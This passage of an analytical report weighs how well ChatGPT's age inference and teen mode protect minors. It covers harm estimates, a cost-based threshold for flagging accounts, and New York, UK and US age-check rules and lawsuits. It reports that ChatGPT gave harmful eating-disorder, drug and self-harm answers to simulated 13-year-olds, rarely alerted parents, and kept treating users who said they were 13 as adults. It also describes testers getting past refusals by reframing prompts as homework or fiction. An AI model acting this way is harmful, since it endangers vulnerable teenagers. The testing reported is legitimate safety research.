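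Twelve million misses cause 120 extra cases a year if the difference in risk is 1 in 100,000, and 12,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. These two risks differ by a factor of 100, while the published miss rate is consistent with 2.6 million to 12 million missed minors, roughly a fivefold range.

The plausible range depends on the harm. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a year, so a group of 12 million would have fewer than 1,200 suicides a year from all causes. A difference of 1 in 1,000 is therefore impossible for suicide. A difference of 1 in 100,000 is conceivable, though it would mean that the ordinary version raised these teenagers' suicide rate by more than a tenth. For more common harms, such as a worsening eating disorder, 1 in 1,000 is possible.

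### Evidence on the difference in risk

Adam Raine and Megan Garcia's son, both teenagers, died after long conversations with chatbots, and their families sued. Lawsuits like these may establish that a chatbot contributed to a death, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many other teenagers had similar conversations and came to no harm. They also can't show whether a teen mode would have prevented either death.

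Tests in which researchers pose as teenagers come closer to measuring the difference. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that now also calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, released the latest, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), its researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts with birth dates for 13-year-olds in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, and sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs. They marked an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable such behaviour, or made it seem positive or normal.

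ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of the prompts overall and to 50% of those about eating disorders. The researchers then retried the prompts that had produced safe answers, disguising them as homework or fiction, and the harmful share of all prompts rose to 82%. The disguise therefore worked on about 49 of the 71 retried prompts, or seven in ten.

The 41% comes from prompts that the researchers chose for their riskiness, so it is weak evidence about teenagers' ordinary conversations. CCDH also defined harm broadly, counting an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even when it included a warning and a crisis helpline. The 82% shows what a persistent teenager could get. The second round could only raise the figure, because nobody retried the prompts that had already produced harmful answers.

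CCDH had linked each account to an adult's account in the same country to see whether ChatGPT would warn a parent. The Irish parent account received two alerts and the British one received one, all about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received none. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's conclusion that the chatbot failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where it should have.

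Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that in a similar test in October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received two alerts across 450 prompts. It also reports that OpenAI rejected the findings and defended the way it links accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports the company's objection that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The objection may have some merit, because the institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tests on new accounts could therefore understate how often alerts reach the parents of long-term users. Parents of a teenager who opens an account in the middle of a crisis would still receive no alert.

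The formula needs a comparison of the teen and ordinary versions at the same moment, and neither group published one. The nearest substitute is CCDH's earlier test, from August 2025, a year before ChatGPT for Teens. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes three accounts that simulated 13-year-olds, and the researchers then repeated their questions on a larger scale. Vilcarino's (2025) *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* reports that they classed 638 of 1,200 answers, or 53%, as harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still refining the chatbot, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

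A fall from 53% to 41% suggests some improvement, but the two tests used different designs, and OpenAI changed the underlying models in between. The 2025 accounts also belonged to simulated children, not adults. The Youth AI Safety Institute made a tighter comparison by sending the same prompts through the same kinds of teen accounts before and after the August 2026 launch. After the launch, ChatGPT still missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the Institute thought warranted, and it fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. This comparison shows what the launch changed for someone OpenAI had already identified as a teenager, but it again leaves out the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

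With the 12-point fall as a crude stand-in for the effect of teen mode, a rough calculation has three steps:

1. In a study led by RAND, an American research institute, and published in November 2025, about one in eight young people had used AI chatbots for mental-health advice. If the same share of the 12 million missed minors asks one risky question a year, 1.5 million do.
2. If 12% of them receive a harmful answer that teen mode would have blocked, that makes 180,000 harmful answers.
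3. If 1 in 1,000 of those answers leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, the misses cause 180 cases a year. The difference in risk is then 1.5 in 100,000.

The third step is a guess, because no published study seems to have measured how often a harmful chatbot answer leads to harm. The proportion surely differs between, say, drug use and suicide. At 1 in 10,000 the total would be 18 cases, and at 1 in 100 it would be 1,800. Teen mode may even increase the risk for minors whom it would drive to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

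### Minors who never reach teen mode

The Youth AI Safety Institute also registered test accounts as adults and used them as teenagers would. In repeated tests over many days, ChatGPT never moved these accounts into teen mode, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

This is the only public test of whether ChatGPT notices a minor who poses as an adult, and its result fits badly with a sensitivity of 88%, which would put the chance of missing three such accounts in a row under 0.2%. However, the testers were presumably adults on new accounts, and OpenAI relies on patterns that take time to build up, so the system might classify a real 13-year-old differently after a few months. The result lends some support to the less favorable reading of the 12% figure, that it covers all minors and the software finds fewer than half of those who lied about their age. A chatbot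 that keeps treating a user as an adult after the user has said "I'm 13" also ignores the most easily obtained evidence of age.

### Why a leaky teen mode makes each correct flag worth less

The difference in risk shrinks when teen mode fails to protect the minors in it. Suppose the billion-account service has 100 million minors, its check flags 88 million of them, and the ordinary version causes serious harm to 1 minor in 10,000 each year. The table shows what happens as teen mode prevents less of that harm.

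| Share of the harm that teen mode prevents | Cases among 12 million missed minors | Cases among 88 million flagged minors | Total cases | Cases prevented by finding every missed minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 75% | 1,200 | 2,200 | 3,400 | 900 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 4,400 | 5,600 | 600 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 6,600 | 7,800 | 300 |
| 0% | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 | 0 |

If teen mode prevents a quarter of the harm, a perfect age check would avoid 300 cases a year. Improving teen mode until it prevented half the harm would avoid 2,200, without restricting any more adults. The fall from 53% to 41% in CCDH's tests is a bit under a quarter, so the fourth row is closest to the evidence, though that evidence is weak.

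The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence. Even when a minor is correctly flagged, the child may end up worse off than before if a parent stops paying attention because the account is labeled as a teen's.

### A rule for setting the threshold

An inference system gives each account a probability *p* that it belongs to a minor. Let C_m be the cost of leaving a minor in the ordinary version and C_a the cost of putting an adult in teen mode. Flagging an account is a mistake only if its owner is an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_a. Leaving the account alone is a mistake only if its owner is a minor, so its expected cost is p × C_m. The company should flag when leaving the account alone would cost more:

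p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_a

which rearranges to

p > C_a ÷ (C_a + C_m)

If missing a minor is 20 times as bad as restricting an adult, the company minimizes expected harm by restricting accounts with at least a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of belonging to a minor. Among accounts right at that threshold, it restricts 20 adults for every minor it protects. Most flagged accounts are more likely than that to belong to minors, so the overall ratio of adults to minors is lower.

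The next table applies the rule to two accounts from the earlier Bayes example. One is new, so its probability of belonging to a minor is the share of minors among ChatGPT's users, about 12.5%. The other belongs to someone who gives an adult birth date but asks about school subjects in the afternoons, which brought the probability to 30%.

| Cost of a missed minor, relative to a restricted adult | Threshold | New account (12.5%) | Schoolwork in the afternoons (30%) |
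|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Ordinary version | Ordinary version |
| 3 times | 25% | Ordinary version | Teen mode |
| 7 times | 12.5% | On the line | Teen mode |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Teen mode | Teen mode |
| 100 times | 1% | Teen mode | Teen mode |

Anyone who thinks a missed minor is more than seven times as bad as a restricted adult should therefore want every new account to start in teen mode, as Discord's do, unless the stated birth date is strong evidence by itself. It is fairly strong in the billion-account model. When 22 million minors pose as adults, only 2.4% of the accounts with adult birth dates belong to minors, so starting all of those accounts in teen mode would be justified only if a missed minor were more than 41 times as bad as a restricted adult.

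The rule also applies to the trade-off from the same model, in which a company could catch 1.1 million more minors by restricting 9 million more adults, or about eight adults for each minor. That is worthwhile if missing one minor is considered as bad as restricting 20 adults, but not if it is considered only as bad as restricting five.

The threshold also depends on how well teen mode works, because C_m includes only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If a ratio of 20 to 1 is right when teen mode works perfectly, a teen mode that prevents only a quarter of the harm lowers the ratio to 5 to 1. The threshold then rises from 4.8% to 16.7%, so a new account belongs in the ordinary version after all. By this logic, a company with a poor teen mode should flag fewer people, though most people would rather it fixed teen mode.

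The harm formula makes a ratio of 20 restricted adults to 1 missed minor easier to judge by converting it into restricted adults per serious case. If the difference in risk is 1 in 100,000, it takes 100,000 missed minors to produce one serious case, so the ratio treats one case as equal to 2 million restricted adults. If the difference is 1 in 1,000, one case equals 20,000 restricted adults. If each of the 2 million adults spent three minutes on a selfie, the total would be 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. That burden seems reasonable to prevent a teenager's death, but much less so if the harm is milder or many of the adults never get out of teen mode.

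The single threshold treats all minors alike. A company more concerned about missing 13-year-olds than 17-year-olds can assign a different harm to missing each age. It would then flag an account when the expected harm of leaving it alone, summed over the ages the user might be, exceeds the expected harm of restricting an adult. Suppose missing a 17-year-old is 5 times as bad as restricting an adult, and missing a 13-year-old is 50 times as bad. If the user is either 17 or an adult, a flag is justified when the probability that they are 17 exceeds 16.7%, while the threshold is 2% if the user is either 13 or an adult.

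All of this assumes the probabilities are right, meaning that about 5% of accounts with a score of 5% belong to minors.

### What each view implies about costs

Companies that infer age and let adults appeal set C_a low, because an adult can undo the mistake. If every wrongly flagged adult took a selfie, and doing so were a twentieth as burdensome as staying in teen mode, a 20 to 1 ratio would become 400 to 1 and the threshold would drop to 0.25%. But about half of the adults in Lin and colleagues' experiment refused a face scan. If ChatGPT's users did the same, the average burden of a wrong flag would fall only by about half, making the ratio about 38 to 1 and the threshold 2.6%. The threshold implied by "when in doubt" therefore depends heavily on how many adults appeal.

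Supporters of active checks add a third option, which is to ask. Asking imposes a small cost *c* on each adult and stops a share *s* of the minors, so it beats doing nothing when

p > c ÷ (c + s × C_m)

Whether a service should check everyone can depend on how many adults complete the check. With the same invented values for each harm and a check that stops 90% of minors, asking a user to complete it is worthwhile once the probability that the user is a minor reaches 0.28%. Since 2.4% of the accounts with adult birth dates belong to minors, the service should ask everyone. But if half the adults refuse and lose access, the average harm to an adult is about ten times higher. Asking is then worthwhile only above 2.8%, so the service should not ask everyone.

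People who want minors off chatbots altogether, such as Garcia, consider a missed minor very harmful. They also have to count a restricted adult as a greater harm, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses the whole service. If both harms become five times as large, the threshold stays the same, but accuracy matters more.

Critics of compulsory checks assign a higher value to C_a, the harm of restricting an adult, because they count the loss of privacy and anonymity as well as the lost features. Many of them would also lower C_m, the harm of missing a minor, by making the ordinary version safer for everybody. If the ordinary version became as safe for a 15-year-old as teen mode, C_m would be zero, and flagging a user would not be justified however likely they were to be a minor.

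The privacy group EPIC (2025) proposed a different arrangement in its comments on New York's draft rules for social media. Platforms would turn the restricted features off for everyone and determine age only when a user asked to turn them on. Every account would in effect start out flagged as a minor's, and only adults who wanted the features would have to go through a check. The burden on adults therefore depends on how many of them want the features. Most adults probably want a personalised social media feed, but only a small minority may want some of what ChatGPT's teen mode blocks, such as violent role play.

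### New York's numerical limits

New York is the clearest example of a government that sets a numerical limit on how many minors an age check may miss. The attorney general's final rules under the state's SAFE for Kids Act keep the limits she proposed in 2025 and take effect on January 25, 2027, unless a court blocks them. The rules apply to social media platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds of other people's posts, so they don't cover a chatbot like ChatGPT. For 100 million minors spread evenly across ages 13 to 17, the limits would allow the following misses.

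| Age | Minors | Share who may pass as adults | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 |
| 14 | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 |
| 15 | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 |
| 16 | 20 million | 8% | 1.6 million |
| 17 | 20 million | 15% | 3 million |
| **Total** | **100 million** | **5.6%** | **5.6 million** |

More than half of the permitted misses are 17-year-olds. ChatGPT's reported 12% miss rate, if it covers all minors, is about twice the overall rate that a New York platform with the same users would be allowed. It is unclear from the numbers alone whether the limits are looser for older teenagers because misses are thought to matter less at 17 or just because the task is difficult.

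The real number of misses could be lower than 5.6 million because the platform must treat every user as a minor until a check shows otherwise, so only minors who try to pass a check can be missed. If 22% of minors tried, the limits would allow about 1.2 million misses. The number could also be much higher than 5.6 million because the limits apply to each method separately, and platforms will offer several. If every minor tried two methods that each just met the limits, and the errors were independent, 10.6 million would get through.

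The limits cap only missed minors, so a check that rejected everyone would satisfy them. Rescorla and Cooper (2025) raised this problem in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments* while the rules were still a draft. The draft had a second standard, the "total accuracy minimum", which also counts inconclusive results and which at least one method must meet. It was meant to ensure that virtually all users could complete some check. They pointed out that this standard measures only how often a method returns an answer, so an unlimited share of those answers could be wrong rejections of adults.

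Rescorla and Cooper proposed a limit on the share of adults who can't prove their age by any of the methods on offer. The limit would apply to a sequence of fallback methods as a whole. To show how large that share might be, they gave figures for Americans and others aged 18 to 29. Email-based checks from Verifymy, a British vendor, had failure rates of 11% to 25%, depending on age and sex. The attorney general's office had argued that platforms already have a commercial reason to let adults through. Rescorla and Cooper replied that extra methods require money and support staff, so a platform might leave out the adults who are expensive to serve. They admitted that there was too little evidence to say what the limit should be.

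The final rules did not adopt a limit of this kind, but they will produce some of the missing evidence. Inside Privacy reports that platforms must have each method's wrong rejections tested every year. They must also keep monthly counts of how many users tried each method, how many had their age determined by it, and how many the platform later reclassified from adult to minor. Rescorla and Cooper had asked for public certification reports. Platforms must keep the test results for at least ten years, according to ZwillGen, but outsiders may not be able to see them.

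Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat. Rescorla and Cooper objected that this percentage depends on which tricks the tester tries and how often. They also objected that a platform might have to collect precise location data to catch people using VPNs. They would have preferred a standard stated in words.

### Standards without numbers

Under the UK standard, Ofcom judges whether an age check is "highly effective" by asking whether it is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but sets no maximum error rate for any of these. Biometric Update's *New York’s proposed age assurance rules ‘clearest and smartest’ to emerge* called minimum performance levels the piece missing from the British legislation. The age-check industry, which would welcome a target it can certify against, makes the same complaint.

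A numerical error limit would have ruled out some of the weaknesses that Ofcom found, such as services with no challenge age. In the Australian trial, Yoti's software passed 25% of 17-year-olds at a pass mark of exactly 18. New York's limit is 15%, so a platform with that setting would fail certification there. Unlike New York's limits, a general standard lets a regulator assess the whole arrangement, including retries, fallback methods and appeals, and object when two checks that are adequate separately are poor in combination.

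Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, also sets its standard in words rather than numbers. It requires "proportionate age assurance" from websites that minors are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has sued to stop the law, complaining that the state does not clearly define the standard or protect companies that choose one method over another (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

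New York's precision hasn't prevented a lawsuit either. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice sued in federal court on November 23, 2026, arguing that the rules interfere with how platforms arrange speech and burden adults' privacy. In a public statement, NetChoice goes further, saying that every user must hand over sensitive identifying information so that platforms can screen out minors. That overstates the rules, which require platforms to offer at least one method that doesn't need a government document, and an email check collects less information than a passport check.

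The courts are divided. NetChoice says it has won injunctions against similar laws in California and Arkansas. But in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media, and in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornography sites. Techdirt, a blog that opposes these laws, had warned that the Supreme Court's reasoning would spread beyond pornography. If that reasoning spreads, states will have more freedom to decide which errors adults must put up with.

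### Chatbot laws and lawsuits

Laws written for chatbots have so far been less exact than New York's social media rules. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, sets no error rate for age checks. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users of any age, and it adds duties towards users they *know* to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. The law gives companies little reason to look for minors, because the extra duties probably don't apply to a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult.

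By contrast, the GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify every user's age. As introduced, it would not accept a typed-in birth date and would ban AI companions for minors. In terms of the cost rule, companies would have to ask everyone, whatever the probability that a given user is a minor. The bill sets no numerical limit on missed minors or on adults who fail the check. The missing limit on adults matters more than it does in New York, where an adult without suitable evidence would only see a different feed, because under the ban that adult would lose the companion chatbot entirely.

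State attorneys general are suing AI companies over alleged harm to children. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, and CCDH says its research is helping the state's case. Florida had sued in June. Oregon and Virginia have also sued over sexualised images of children that Grok created. Cases like these could penalise a company for missing a minor, but also for failing to protect one it had correctly identified, which makes them the legal pressure most likely to improve teen mode itself. They impose no comparable penalty for restricting an adult. A company that fears such suits more than it fears annoyed customers therefore has a reason to lower its threshold, even if its teen mode does too little to justify the extra flags.
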